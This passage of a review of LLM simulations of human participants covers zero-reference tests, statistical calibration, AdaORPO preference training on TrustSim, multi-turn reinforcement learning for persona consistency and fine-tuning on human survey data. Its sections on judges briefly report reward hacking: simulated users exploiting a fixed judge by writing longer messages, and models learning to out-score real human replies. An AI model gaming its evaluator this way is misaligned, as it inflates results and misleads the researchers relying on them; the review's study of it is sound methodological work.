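The 58 matches are therefore not evidence that GPT-4 can predict effects, but the 16 matches are, because GPT-4 would have produced only one or two if it had ignored the intervention.

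Shao and colleagues then ran a preregistered test with Claude Sonnet 5.5. They rebuilt two experiments on climate attitudes, giving each agent the earlier answers of one real participant. In one experiment, some of the 4,003 American participants read that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming, and the rest did not. The message hardly changed people's intentions to speak out, with an effect of 0.007 standard deviations and a standard error of 0.028. The zero reference therefore passed at the chosen margin of 0.10 (0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 ≈ 0.053). Claude also passed, with an effect of 0.028, as did two other models, although their effects were negative. Across both experiments, Claude passed three of the four tests on intentions, while the zero reference passed all four.

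People's beliefs about what others think did change, by 0.351 standard deviations, but the agents' beliefs changed by only 0.065. A researcher who looked only at intentions would have missed this. Claude did get one part right, since agents that had underestimated support the most also revised their estimates the most, as people do. Its underreaction is the opposite of the inflation in Cui and colleagues' study, so researchers cannot correct every simulation by shrinking its effects. (Claude recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts but never recalled the 79% figure.)

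The human study also limits how precise a comparison can be, however many agents the researcher adds. When the human and simulated estimates are independent, no simulation can pass at a margin smaller than 1.645 times the standard error of the human estimate. For a simple experiment with two equal groups, a margin of 0.10 standard deviations requires about 540 people in each group, and a margin of 0.20 requires about 136.

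Replication is also difficult when simulated participants have little room to improve. In a human experiment on group discussion, an AI facilitator helped five-person groups mention 2.9 more of 30 facts. Groups of Claude agents already mentioned 27.24 facts on average without help, so a facilitator could have added at most 2.76.

Shao and colleagues recommend five steps:

1. Decide what the simulation is for, which effect matters and how large an error would be acceptable.
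2. Calculate from the human data whether the zero reference passes and whether the human study is precise enough.
3. Run the simulation and report whether it separates from the zero reference.
4. Add checks that fit the claim, such as whether beliefs move in the expected direction, whether the agents have room to improve and whether the scoring is equally accurate in every condition.
5. Report all the outcomes, including those that did not match.

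They added the zero-reference check after seeing the results of the climate test, so its use there is exploratory. But the calculation needs only published human figures, so other researchers can easily repeat it.

### When simulated answers count as evidence

A simulation that passes all these checks has done well on one experiment. To replace people in the next one, it must meet two more requirements, which Hullman and colleagues take from work by Ludwig and colleagues. The model must not have trained on any of the scenarios to which the researcher wants to generalise. Its errors must also not change the estimate of interest, as they would if they differed between the conditions or groups being compared.

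High accuracy does not guarantee the second condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Checking the condition properly requires human answers to the new experiment, and a researcher who has those no longer needs simulated ones. Hullman and colleagues therefore reject using simulated answers alone to confirm a hypothesis.

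They recommend statistical calibration instead, which combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. In one version, the researcher simulates the human participants as well as many additional people and calculates

corrected effect = human effect − λ × (simulated effect for the same participants − simulated effect for the additional people).

Suppose the human effect is 5 points, the simulated effect for the same participants is 12, and the simulated effect for 10,000 additional people is 11. With λ set to 1, the corrected effect is 5 − (12 − 11) = 4 points. The model exaggerates the effect in both simulated figures, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels the exaggeration. The remaining difference adjusts for chance features of the small human sample. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ is near zero if the simulation is useless.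 The method assumes that both sets of people come from the same population and that the model was not trained on the human answers.

The gains so far are small. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Another study applied the method to two large social surveys, with 100 human responses as the ground truth, and gained up to 14%.

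Hullman and colleagues are more open to using simulations to choose which experiments to run on people, but they warn about false positives. Suppose 10 of 100 possible designs have a real effect. At the rates in Cui and colleagues' study, a simulation would find an effect in 77% of those and in 75% of the rest. It would select about 8 designs that work and 68 that don't, so a selected design would be hardly more likely to work than one picked at random. Ranking designs by predicted effect should do better, given GPT-4's high correlations, but nobody knows how reliable such rankings are in most fields. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report how they used simulations to choose their experiments, together with the human results, so that others can find out.

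## AdaORPO: training on preferred answers

Calibration corrects a simulation's results but leaves the model unchanged. Another approach is to retrain the model to simulate people better. In the paper that introduced TrustSim, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the seven open-weight models with a method they call AdaORPO. All seven then passed more of the benchmark's questions, with gains ranging from less than one percentage point to nine. But GPT-4o both chose the training examples and graded the results, so the gains may partly reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

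### Building the training pairs

AdaORPO is a form of preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more likely than the rejected one. Huang and colleagues already had replies from 14 models to every TrustSim question, along with GPT-4o's verdicts and ratings. To train GLM-4, for example, they take each prompt on which GLM-4 failed and use its reply as the rejected answer. The preferred answer is the highest-rated passing reply from another model. GLM-4 therefore learns to imitate whichever other model GPT-4o rated highest on that prompt, which may be GPT-4o itself.

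A strong model gets few training examples because it fails few prompts. Huang and colleagues used half of the 740 items for training and half for testing. At their usual failure rates, Llama-3.1-70B would have about 22 open-ended pairs to learn from and Mistral-7B about 134. The paper doesn't give the actual number of pairs, but it reports that training ran through the data 20 times.

How the method handles self-report questions is unclear. GPT-4o grades replies to these questions only as pass or fail, so no single reply is rated highest. Huang and colleagues may have picked any passing reply, or trained on open-ended questions alone. In the second case, the gains on self-report questions would be more impressive, because they would have carried over from a different kind of question.

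### The ORPO loss

AdaORPO is based on odds ratio preference optimisation, which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) introduced in *ORPO* to fix a weakness in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on preferred answers only, the rejected answers also became more likely, because good and bad answers to a question share much of their vocabulary and format, and supervised fine-tuning does not penalise the bad ones.

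ORPO adds such a penalty. Let P be the model's average probability per word of an answer (a geometric mean, so long answers are not at a disadvantage). The odds of the answer are

odds = P / (1 − P).

If R is the odds of the preferred answer divided by the odds of the rejected one, then

loss = −log P(preferred) + λ × (−log[R / (1 + R)]).

Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer. The second term, the odds-ratio loss, falls as the odds of the preferred answer rise relative to those of the other answer, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

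Suppose the shy pupil's model starts out favouring the study group, with P = 0.6 for that answer and 0.4 for the preferred one, in which he struggles on alone. Training then reverses the two probabilities:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P of the preferred answer | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| P of the rejected answer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Imitation loss | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Odds ratio R | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| Odds-ratio loss | 1.18 | 0.37 |
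| Total loss with λ = 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.55 |

Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.1. At that weight, the imitation term accounts for about five-sixths of the fall in the total loss, so the model learns mainly by copying preferred answers. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern with Mistral-7B, where λ = 0.1 made preferred answers more likely but did not make rejected ones less likely. Raising λ to 1 did make rejected answers less likely. It also improved role-play on a general benchmark, though it somewhat lowered performance in mathematics and reasoning. A higher value might therefore have suited TrustSim better.

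Huang and colleagues print a formula that has the ratio of the two probabilities where ORPO has the ratio of the odds. They also call the term an "ordinal regression loss", but the "OR" in ORPO stands for odds ratio. Ordinal regression is an unrelated statistical method for predicting ordered categories, such as ratings from 1 to 5.

This difference would matter if the code followed the printed formula. In the example, the probability ratio after training is only 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. To reach the same loss as the odds ratio of 2.25, the model would have to push the rejected answer down from 0.4 to about 0.27. Hong and colleagues chose odds to avoid pushing rejected answers down too hard. In their comparison, the probability ratio quickly made rejected answers extremely unlikely, which they warn can damage a model's writing because those answers contain many good words. But Huang and colleagues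 cite the original method and use a value of λ and a base learning rate that also appear in Hong and colleagues' experiments, so they may well have run standard ORPO and made the mistake only in the write-up.

Their label for AdaORPO, "reinforcement learning", is also loose. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes new answers during training, a scorer rates them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can therefore find answers that were not in any dataset. With AdaORPO, both answers in every pair exist before training starts, and the model writes no new ones during training. Hong and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as a competing method to ORPO, and *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) classes ORPO as a "one-stage" direct alignment method because it combines imitation and preference training in one step.

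### The adaptive learning rate

The "Ada" in AdaORPO refers to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. Huang and colleagues want the model to take larger steps when the preferred answers are better. They process the pairs in batches of eight and set

learning rate = 0.000008 × average rating of the batch's preferred answers.

Each preferred answer is the best of up to 13 candidates, so nearly all of them are probably rated 4 or 5. If the batch averages lie between 4.5 and 5, the learning rate stays between 0.000036 and 0.000040, which is at least 4.5 times the base rate and varies by about 11% from batch to batch. An ordinary schedule in the same training run changes the rate much more, lowering it steadily as training proceeds.

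The adaptive version may therefore work mainly as plain ORPO with a larger fixed learning rate. This is an inference, because the paper does not report the ratings of the preferred answers. Huang and colleagues compare AdaORPO with a version "without Ada", which presumably used the base rate of 0.000008. Plain ORPO at a fixed rate of about 0.000038 would have been a better comparison, because any remaining advantage would have to come from the adaptation.

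The paper is also ambiguous about which score multiplies the rate. It defines the multiplier as an average rating, but then says that the calculation uses the satisfaction rate. If it does use the satisfaction rate, the multiplier is always 1, because every preferred answer has already passed, and AdaORPO is identical to plain ORPO.

### Results for seven models

The table shows satisfaction rates in per cent before training, after plain ORPO and after AdaORPO:

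| Model | Self-report: before | Plain | AdaORPO | Open-ended: before | Plain | AdaORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 75.7 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.5 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 82.2 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 81.5 |
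| Mixtral-8×7B | 70.5 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.6 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

The three weakest models gained the most, between 6.6 and 9.2 points. They had the most room to improve and the most training pairs. AdaORPO removed 25–29% of their self-report failures, compared with 16–18% for the other four models. Average ratings of open-ended replies rose by 0.04 to 0.11 on the five-point scale.

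Switching from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, a model of nearly the same size, would have helped more than training Mistral-7B did. After training, Mistral-7B is still 12 points behind the untrained Llama-3.1-8B on self-report questions and 15 points behind on open-ended ones.

Most of the improvement comes from plain ORPO. Averaged over the seven models, plain ORPO raised the self-report rate by 4.1 points and the open-ended rate by 3.1, while AdaORPO raised them by 4.5 and 4.1. For Qwen-2.5-72B, plain ORPO did better than AdaORPO on self-report questions (86.5% against 85.3%) and had a slightly higher average rating. Huang and colleagues nevertheless write that the comparison "consistently" favours the adaptive rate.

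AdaORPO has the higher satisfaction rate in the other 13 of the 14 comparisons. If the two methods were identical and the comparisons independent, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries. The comparisons are not fully independent, but the result is still evidence against the multiplier always being 1. It is consistent with a real but small advantage, which a larger fixed learning rate could explain just as well as the adaptation.

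The study has no version trained by imitation alone, so it cannot show whether the rejected answers contributed anything. Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that rejected answers can help. On two datasets of general requests, a model trained to predict human preferences scored ORPO's answers higher than those of imitation-only models in 69–84% of comparisons. But they trained the ORPO models for up to ten passes through the data and the imitation-only models for one, which may account for some of the difference.

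### How certain the gains are

The test half contains about 370 items, so a model that passes 80% of them has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. For a difference between two independent scores, the margin is nearly 6 points. By this standard, only three of the seven models (GLM-4, Mixtral and Mistral-7B) gained more than chance would explain.

A paired analysis would be more precise if each model answered the same questions before and after training. It compares the number of failures that training fixed with the number of passes that it spoiled:

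z = (fixed − spoiled) / √(fixed + spoiled).

A z above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-4's gain on self-report questions amounts to about 24 of 370 items. If training corrected 30 answers and made 6 correct ones wrong, z is 24/√36 = 4, which is strong evidence of improvement. If it corrected 90 and made 66 wrong, the net gain is the same, but z is 24/√156 ≈ 1.9, which is weaker evidence. Only item-by-item results could show which case applies.

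For the strongest models, even item-by-item results would not rule out chance as the explanation for the gains. Llama-3.1-70B's gain of 1.1 points is about four items. Even if training fixed four answers and spoiled none, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The largest difference between AdaORPO and plain ORPO for any one model is 1.5 points, or about five items.

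The untrained models also seem to have been scored on a different set of questions from the trained ones. The gains that Huang and colleagues describe are consistent with a baseline of the published scores for all 740 items, and they do not say that they recalculated those scores on the test half. A random half can easily be slightly easier than the full set. By chance alone, GLM-4's untrained score on the test half could differ from its overall score by about 3 points, and Llama-3.1-70B's by nearly 2. That could account for all of Llama-3.1-70B's gain, but not all of GLM-4's. The comparison between plain ORPO and AdaORPO avoids this problem if both used the same test half.

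Answers may also have leaked between the training and test halves. If Huang and colleagues split the data by question, a model could train on the pupil's self-report question and then be tested on his open-ended one, which has the same answer key. Splitting by item would prevent this, but they do not say which method they used.

Huang and colleagues also do not report the inconsistency rate after training, although they introduce AdaORPO as a remedy for inconsistency. The new satisfaction rates only narrow it to a wide range. Mistral-7B's inconsistency rate was around 30% or more before training and, given those satisfaction rates, could be anywhere from 5% to 53% afterwards. The loss function treats every question separately and never compares an agent's two answers, so any improvement in internal consistency would be a by-product.

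### What the models learn from GPT-4o

GPT-4o's ratings determine which answers fail, which passing answer is best and whether training has worked. A model that learned to write in a style GPT-4o rates highly would therefore show the same gains as one that learned to play characters better. Choosing the top-rated answer makes this worse, because when ratings contain errors, the highest of 13 is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. The training examples therefore over-represent whatever GPT-4o overrates. LLM judges agree only partly with human raters on role-play, and Huang and colleagues did not have people or a second model grade the trained models' replies.

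The same group also wrote the training and test items in the same format, and in the answer marked correct, the character usually acts on the trait in the description. A model could raise its score by learning a general habit of finding the most striking trait and expressing it without reservations. That habit would help on the test half but would be harmful in a survey, where most people are less predictable than their descriptions.

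The paper's example of an improvement is the stockbroker of 1928. Before training, GLM-4 produced the uneasy broker who scored 3 out of 5. After training, its broker's view of the market is "overwhelmingly positive". He advises clients to buy and hold, welcomes every dip as a chance to buy more, and describes borrowing as a way to earn even greater rewards. GPT-4o scored this reply 5.

At least one real broker, Charles Merrill, sounded more like the untrained version. According to a biography from the reference publisher EBSCO, he was convinced by early 1928 that share prices bore no relation to reality. In March he advised his clients to take advantage of high prices and "get out of debt". This was more than a year before the crash, so a broker could be this cautious without hindsight.

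Merrill may have been a rare exception among brokers who were mostly as confident as the answer key requires. In that case, an optimistic reply would be the best guess for a single broker. But a researcher who simulates 100 brokers needs some cautious ones, and training on one preferred answer per prompt pushes the model toward producing none. The procedure uses no human answers, so nothing in it could correct the proportion of cautious brokers.

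ORPO may add to this loss of variety. Hong and colleagues drew five answers to each of 160 requests and measured how similar the five were, on a scale where 1 means the same. With the small model Phi-2, the average was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), an older method that also trains on pairs. With Llama-2, the averages were 0.90 and 0.89. But answers to different requests were less alike after ORPO than after DPO. If personas behave like requests, a broker and a schoolboy would differ more after ORPO than after DPO, while 100 brokers would differ less from one another. Hong and colleagues did not measure the models before training, so their figures do not show how much variety ORPO removes.

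*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* argues that models tend to act as an "average persona", which limits their use for studying diverse groups. AdaORPO could replace this persona with a more vivid one and still leave the agents in each group too similar. Even training that made agents better at predicting real individuals would not necessarily make them represent the group better, since Wang and colleagues found that one can improve while the other gets worse.

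Nobody appears to have published a replication of AdaORPO or used it in a later simulation. Later researchers have taken more interest in the benchmark, TrustSim. Mannekote and colleagues, for instance, discuss it among earlier consistency tests and distinguish tests that rely on an LLM's judgment from those with objective measures, such as the dollars sent in a trust game.

The same general recipe has appeared again, though, in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), which describes a platform with four agents. One checks a simulation's answers, a second explains what is wrong with them, a third rewrites the low-scoring ones and a fourth fine-tunes the model on the results. The preferred answers are corrected versions of the model's own replies, whereas AdaORPO takes them from other models. Two very small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, went through four rounds, and supervised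 fine-tuning raised their scores by 3.0–3.7%. People can take over any of the four steps, which could bring in human judgment, but the reported gains are again based on an LLM judge's scores.

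## Reinforcement learning over whole conversations

AdaORPO trains a model on single questions with ready-made answers, so it cannot correct an agent that starts in character but loses the persona twenty replies later. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a model hold whole conversations during training and rewarded it for staying in character. By their measure, this almost eliminated inconsistency in two of three roles. In an independent test, the trained model gave a usable answer to only a fifth of the questions.

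### Training the simulated person

Developers often use a simulated person to train another system, such as an AI tutor, while the simulated person stays fixed. Abdulhai and colleagues instead train the simulated person and keep its conversation partner fixed. They train three roles: a chat partner with a detailed life story, a pupil with one of 27 learning styles, and a patient with one of 100 written conditions, such as severe imposter syndrome.

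They chose the last two because of known failures. Simulated patients tend to go from depressed to thriving within a few replies, after a little advice. In earlier work, a simulated pupil was so easy to persuade that the tutor being trained learned to talk it into a learning style that was easier to teach.

### Three measures of consistency

All three measures use an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B. J(x, y) is 1 if the judge labels y as consistent with x, and 0 otherwise. P is the persona, and r₁ to r_T are the agent's replies.

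Prompt-to-line consistency is a form of persona consistency:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) × Σ J(P, r_t), summed over all replies.

The instantly cured patient fails this check because a cheerful reply does not fit a persona with depression. Ethan fails it too. His persona grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery, but he tells a stranger that he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. The judge marked two of his five replies as inconsistent with his persona, so he scores 0.6.

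Line-to-line consistency is a form of internal consistency:

line-to-line = 1/(T − 1) × Σ min J(r_i, r_t), summed from the second reply, with the minimum over all earlier replies r_i.

Because the formula takes the minimum, a conflict with any one earlier reply is enough to fail, as when a pupil asks for stories and later says that stories confuse her. The formula compares replies two at a time, so it can miss contradictions that appear only when three statements are combined, like the impossible marriage that PICon found.

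For question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes K = 5 multiple-choice questions about the persona, with correct answers a₁ to a_K. The agent answers them at each turn of the conversation, and â_{t,k} is its answer to question k at turn t:

question-and-answer = 1/(TK) × Σ Σ J(a_k, â_{t,k}), summed over turns and questions.

Suppose a patient's persona avoids crowds, but halfway through the conversation he starts to speak warmly of big parties. If he is then asked whether he feels comfortable in a crowd and says yes, he fails that question.

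Line-to-line consistency can be misleading by itself. As conversations got longer, two of the untrained models scored lower on prompt-to-line consistency but higher on line-to-line consistency. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that once an agent has departed from its persona, its wrong replies are consistent with one another. They therefore used only the prompt-to-line score as the reward.

That score also has a weakness, because the judge sees only the persona and a single reply, not the rest of the conversation or even the question that the agent is answering. When Ethan says he has worked with "the non-profit" for over five years, he passes because the judge doesn't know that he means the invented rescue organisation. In another printed conversation, a social work student from Chicago gets a perfect score of 1.0 despite saying in five slightly different ways that food brings people together.

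### How the judge's score becomes a reward

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of reinforcement learning. For the patient, it works roughly like this:

1. The model reads the persona and the conversation so far and writes a reply. The fixed therapist responds, and the two continue to the end of the conversation.
2. The judge scores each of the patient's replies for fit with the persona.
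3. A second network, called the critic, predicts how much reward to expect at each point. If it expected 0.6 and the reply earned 1, the reply did 0.4 better than expected.
4. The algorithm makes replies that beat the prediction more likely and the others less likely. It limits how far one update can change the probabilities, so a few lucky replies can't transform the model.
5. The updated model holds new conversations, and the cycle repeats.

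Unlike in AdaORPO, the model writes its own replies, so it can find better ways to stay in character, but it can also find replies that score well with the judge and would satisfy nobody else.

### Results before and after training

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on dialogues written by three small models and then applied PPO. The table shows prompt-to-line scores for this model and for several untrained ones:

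| Model | Chat partner | Pupil | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 0.871 | 0.511 | 0.665 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.955 | 0.728 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.459 |
| Llama, 70B | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.639 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.619 | 0.824 | 0.657 |
| Llama, 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.980 | 0.826 | 0.561 |
| Llama, 8B, KTO | 0.968 | 0.585 | 0.339 |
| Llama, 8B, PPO | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.904 |

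The paper reports gains over the base model of 58.5%, 20.6% and 37.6%, which are relative increases in the score. Its abstract says that the method reduces inconsistency "by over 55%". If inconsistency is 1 minus the score, the reductions are larger than that in every role:

| Role | Inconsistency before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.381 | 0.019 | 95% |
| Pupil | 0.176 | 0.006 | 97% |
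| Patient | 0.343 | 0.096 | 72% |

The headline is therefore true but understated. It may come from the 58.5% figure, which measures a rise in consistency rather than a fall in inconsistency.

PPO made no visible difference for the chat partner, because supervised fine-tuning had already reached 0.980. Fine-tuning took about 30 minutes and PPO about 10 hours. PPO made a large difference for the patient. Supervised fine-tuning made the patient less consistent than the base model, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on stored replies labelled good or bad, made it much less consistent. One plausible reason is that both methods train on finished conversations, so the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

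The larger untrained models did well as chat partners and pupils, so inconsistency in those roles is mostly a problem of small models. As patients, however, Llama with 70 billion parameters did no better than the version with 8 billion, and Qwen3 did worse.

Training also slowed the patient's drift. The untrained patient's score fell from 0.74 in 10-line conversations to 0.57 in 60-line ones, while the trained patient's fell from 0.95 to 0.88. Prompting can slow drift too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares five kinds of reminder for agents playing people with ADHD. The best kind, an instruction about the specific behaviour that had slipped, cut the rate of decline later in the conversation by 87%, but no reminder stopped the drift completely.

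The scores for the trained models come from 40 conversations per role with only ten personas, which were apparently not new to the models. The same judge provided the training reward and these scores. Abdulhai and colleagues write that human ratings of the trained model support the gains, but they give no figures. They also don't report line-to-line or question-and-answer scores after training, so it is unknown whether those improved.

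### Agreement between the judge and people

To check the judge, Abdulhai and colleagues had 30 people rate replies from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), and counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. The paper gives two sets of results. Kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters.

| | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
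| Kappa, in the text | 0.400 | 0.063 |
| Kappa, in the tables | 0.552 | 0.303 |
| Raw agreement, in the text | 76.7% | 69.2% |
| Raw agreement, in the tables | 80.0% | 72.9% |

One set is probably left over from an earlier draft. The tables also list a kappa of 0.504 for the chat partner's question-and-answer score but raw agreement of only 49.6%, and kappa cannot exceed raw agreement if both describe the same judgments.

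In both sets, the judge agrees with people more than people agree with one another. The paper concludes that the judge is more reliable than human raters, but this doesn't follow. If individual raters make unrelated mistakes, a judge that tracks their shared opinion will agree with each of them more than they agree with one another, even if it also makes mistakes. Low agreement among the raters, especially at 0.063, would also mean that they hardly share a standard for the judge to meet.

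In the printed examples, the judge's verdicts sometimes contradict its explanations. One example is a lesson about Zeus with a college student who likes to connect ideas from different subjects. The judge explains that all five of her replies fit this style, but three of the explanations end with the verdict for a contradiction. She therefore scores 0.4 instead of the 1.0 that the explanations imply.

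If the judge made such mistakes at random, no model could score 0.994. The trained model has probably learned to write replies that are easy for this judge to interpret, as well as replies that fit the persona. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that simulated users trained against a small, fixed model that scored naturalness learned to exploit it within 75 steps, reaching the maximum reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The paper proposes regularly retraining the judge on the simulator's latest conversations.

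### The trained model under PICon

Kim and colleagues used PICon, which interviews an agent with fifty linked questions, to test ten agents that ran on Abdulhai and colleagues' model. The model had not been trained for this test. The agents rarely contradicted themselves, with a non-contradiction rate of 0.96, but only 20% of their replies were substantive answers. Their combined score for internal consistency was 0.31, compared with 0.90 for people.

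Even the 0.96 overstates the model's consistency. It corresponds to about two contradictions in the roughly ten substantive answers an agent gave per interview, while people contradicted themselves about three times in 43 such answers. The agents also failed to confirm 69% of the factual claims that PICon extracted from their replies, compared with 18% for people.

Only 14% of their answers to basic questions, such as birth year and number of children, stayed the same when the interviewer repeated the questions at the end of the interview, and 31% did in a new conversation. When Kim and colleagues turned off random sampling and shuffled the questions, the figure for new conversations fell to 15%, so randomness was not the cause.

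According to Kim and colleagues, the model often gave replies that had nothing to do with the question. The reward could have encouraged this, because a judge that never sees the question cannot penalise an irrelevant reply, and a vague remark that fits the persona is less likely to contradict it than a specific answer. In Abdulhai and colleagues' own quality check, on ten conversations per role, an LLM judge also found weaknesses in the trained patient, giving it 60% for relevance, 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. There are no such figures for the untrained model, so the training may not have caused these weaknesses.

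The comparison with other agents is also unfair to the method. The five best-scoring groups apart from Character.ai's used Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger and newer model than the 8-billion-parameter Llama that Abdulhai and colleagues trained. They trained it to chat, take lessons and talk to a therapist, not to answer an interrogator who demands details such as a manager's name. PPO had not broken the model altogether, since its win rate on a general test of following instructions was about the same after training (22.5%) as before (22.9%).

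These points explain the low rank better than they explain the answers. A chat partner with a life story in its prompt should be able to state its age again when asked a second time. The comparison lacks an interview with the untrained Llama model. If that model also scored about 0.31, the training would have neither helped nor hurt under PICon. If it scored 0.6, training for consistency would have made the agent less usable.

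### When a change of mind is realistic

Abdulhai and colleagues themselves raise another objection, which is that people change their minds, and a reward for matching a fixed description may penalize simulated people for doing so. For example, a simulated patient would get the highest score by never getting better.

In one of their examples, Henry, a construction manager, hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. He deflects the therapist's questions for most of the conversation, then admits he is afraid people will discover he is less put together than he pretends. A therapist would call this progress, but the judge, which is shown the admission without the questions that led to it, marked it as out of character.

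Some of the low scores for untrained patients may therefore reflect reasonable changes rather than sudden cures. A patient who cannot improve is also of little use for training an AI therapist, because good and bad therapy would have the same result.

*PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tries to make change gradual without any training. Its simulated client has a trust level between 1 and 4, which starts at 2.5 and moves by 0.25 or 0.5 after each exchange, depending on how the therapist behaves. Each memory has a trust threshold, so the client will discuss trouble getting out of bed early on, but a childhood rejection only once trust is high. If the therapist asks too soon, the client goes quiet, changes the subject or pushes back. The model receives a sensitive memory only when the client is ready to share it, so it cannot reveal it too early.

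Annotators with a background in psychology rated 80 conversations without knowing which system had produced them. They gave PatientAct 4.15 out of 5 for realism, compared with 3.52 for the best of three competing systems. The sessions lasted only 15 turns, and the study did not test whether trainees learn more from such a client.

The study also suggests that reinforcement learning with an LLM judge as the reward could train away behaviour that people find realistic. Sabour and colleagues removed the step in which the client's emotional reaction determines its behaviour. Human raters scored the reduced version lower on all five scales, while GPT-5.4 scored it higher on all five. For coherence, which measures whether the client remains the same person throughout, the correlation between GPT-5.4's scores and the human raters' scores was only 0.09.

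Several other systems separate what should stay fixed from what may change. In *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), a simulated client's readiness to change rises or falls with what the counsellor says. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) uses a learning algorithm only to choose how the patient should behave, given a psychological state that is updated during the session. A language model then writes the words. For longer-lasting change, *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) accepts a proposed revision of a character's beliefs only after it passes checks against what happened to the character.

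Simulated students need to change more than most simulated people, because lessons are supposed to change them. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate simulator for each real student and scores it on fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how well it reproduces the student's own answers, including mistakes. Responsiveness is how often it moves to the correct answer after a tutor's guidance. In chess, the simulators scored 0.51 for fidelity and 0.91 for responsiveness, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.23 and 0.72 when simulating the same students.

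This measure has the opposite fault to Abdulhai and colleagues' reward. It judges responsiveness against the correct answer rather than what the real student did after the guidance, so a simulated student who always learns gets the top score, even though real students often misunderstand explanations. Yuan and colleagues argue that a simulation of learning must include forgetting as well as gaining skills, and that simulated students must react differently to different kinds of help.

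Comparing replies with those of real people avoids having to decide in advance which changes are justified. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, reward a model for inferring the stance, emotion and other states behind a real user's reply to a particular post or message. The standard can therefore shift with the situation, as the person does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, show a judge a real reply and a simulated one. The judge gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply seems to be), and the reward is

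(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

The cap at 5 was added because, in early experiments, the model learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. The cap may not have been enough. When people tried to pick the real user's message in chatbot conversations, they chose the trained model's 57% of the time, with a margin of 5 points, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. For Reddit comments, they chose the model's 50% of the time, though they found those harder to judge.

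## Fine-tuning on human responses

A model can also be trained directly on real people's answers, without a judge. The model receives a description of a participant and a question, and training makes the participant's answer more likely. Nobody has to decide what a stockbroker or a shy pupil ought to say, which avoids the main weakness of training on a judge's scores.

### Building SocSci210

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from TESS, an American programme that runs experiments on nationally representative samples. An AI agent read the descriptions and data files of 321 separate studies, identified each study's conditions and questions, and wrote code to turn every row of data into a persona, a stimulus and a response. It succeeded with 210 studies. The resulting dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million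 responses from 400,491 people, all to yes-or-no or rating-scale questions.

Kolluri and colleagues deliberately kept people out of this process. A reconstruction counted as successful if the code ran without errors and produced some output, so one with a reversed scale or two swapped conditions could have passed. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, reviewers correct such errors by hand.

In one example, the persona is a 29-year-old woman who has never married, lives in a household of six and is somewhat liberal. She reads about Emily, the daughter of factory workers, who is about to start at a private university, and rates from 1 to 6 how likely she would be to recommend history. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −log P(real answer) over all participants. If 30% of people with her profile choose 4, the average loss is lowest when the model gives 4 a probability of 0.3. Training on one preferred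 answer per prompt would push that probability towards 0 or 1.

Kolluri and colleagues also tried two variants. In one, they gave GPT-4o-mini the participant's real answer, had it write an explanation leading to that answer, and trained the model on both. In the other, they used DPO, with the participant's real answer as the preferred response and the answer of someone with a different profile as the rejected one.

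### Results on unseen studies

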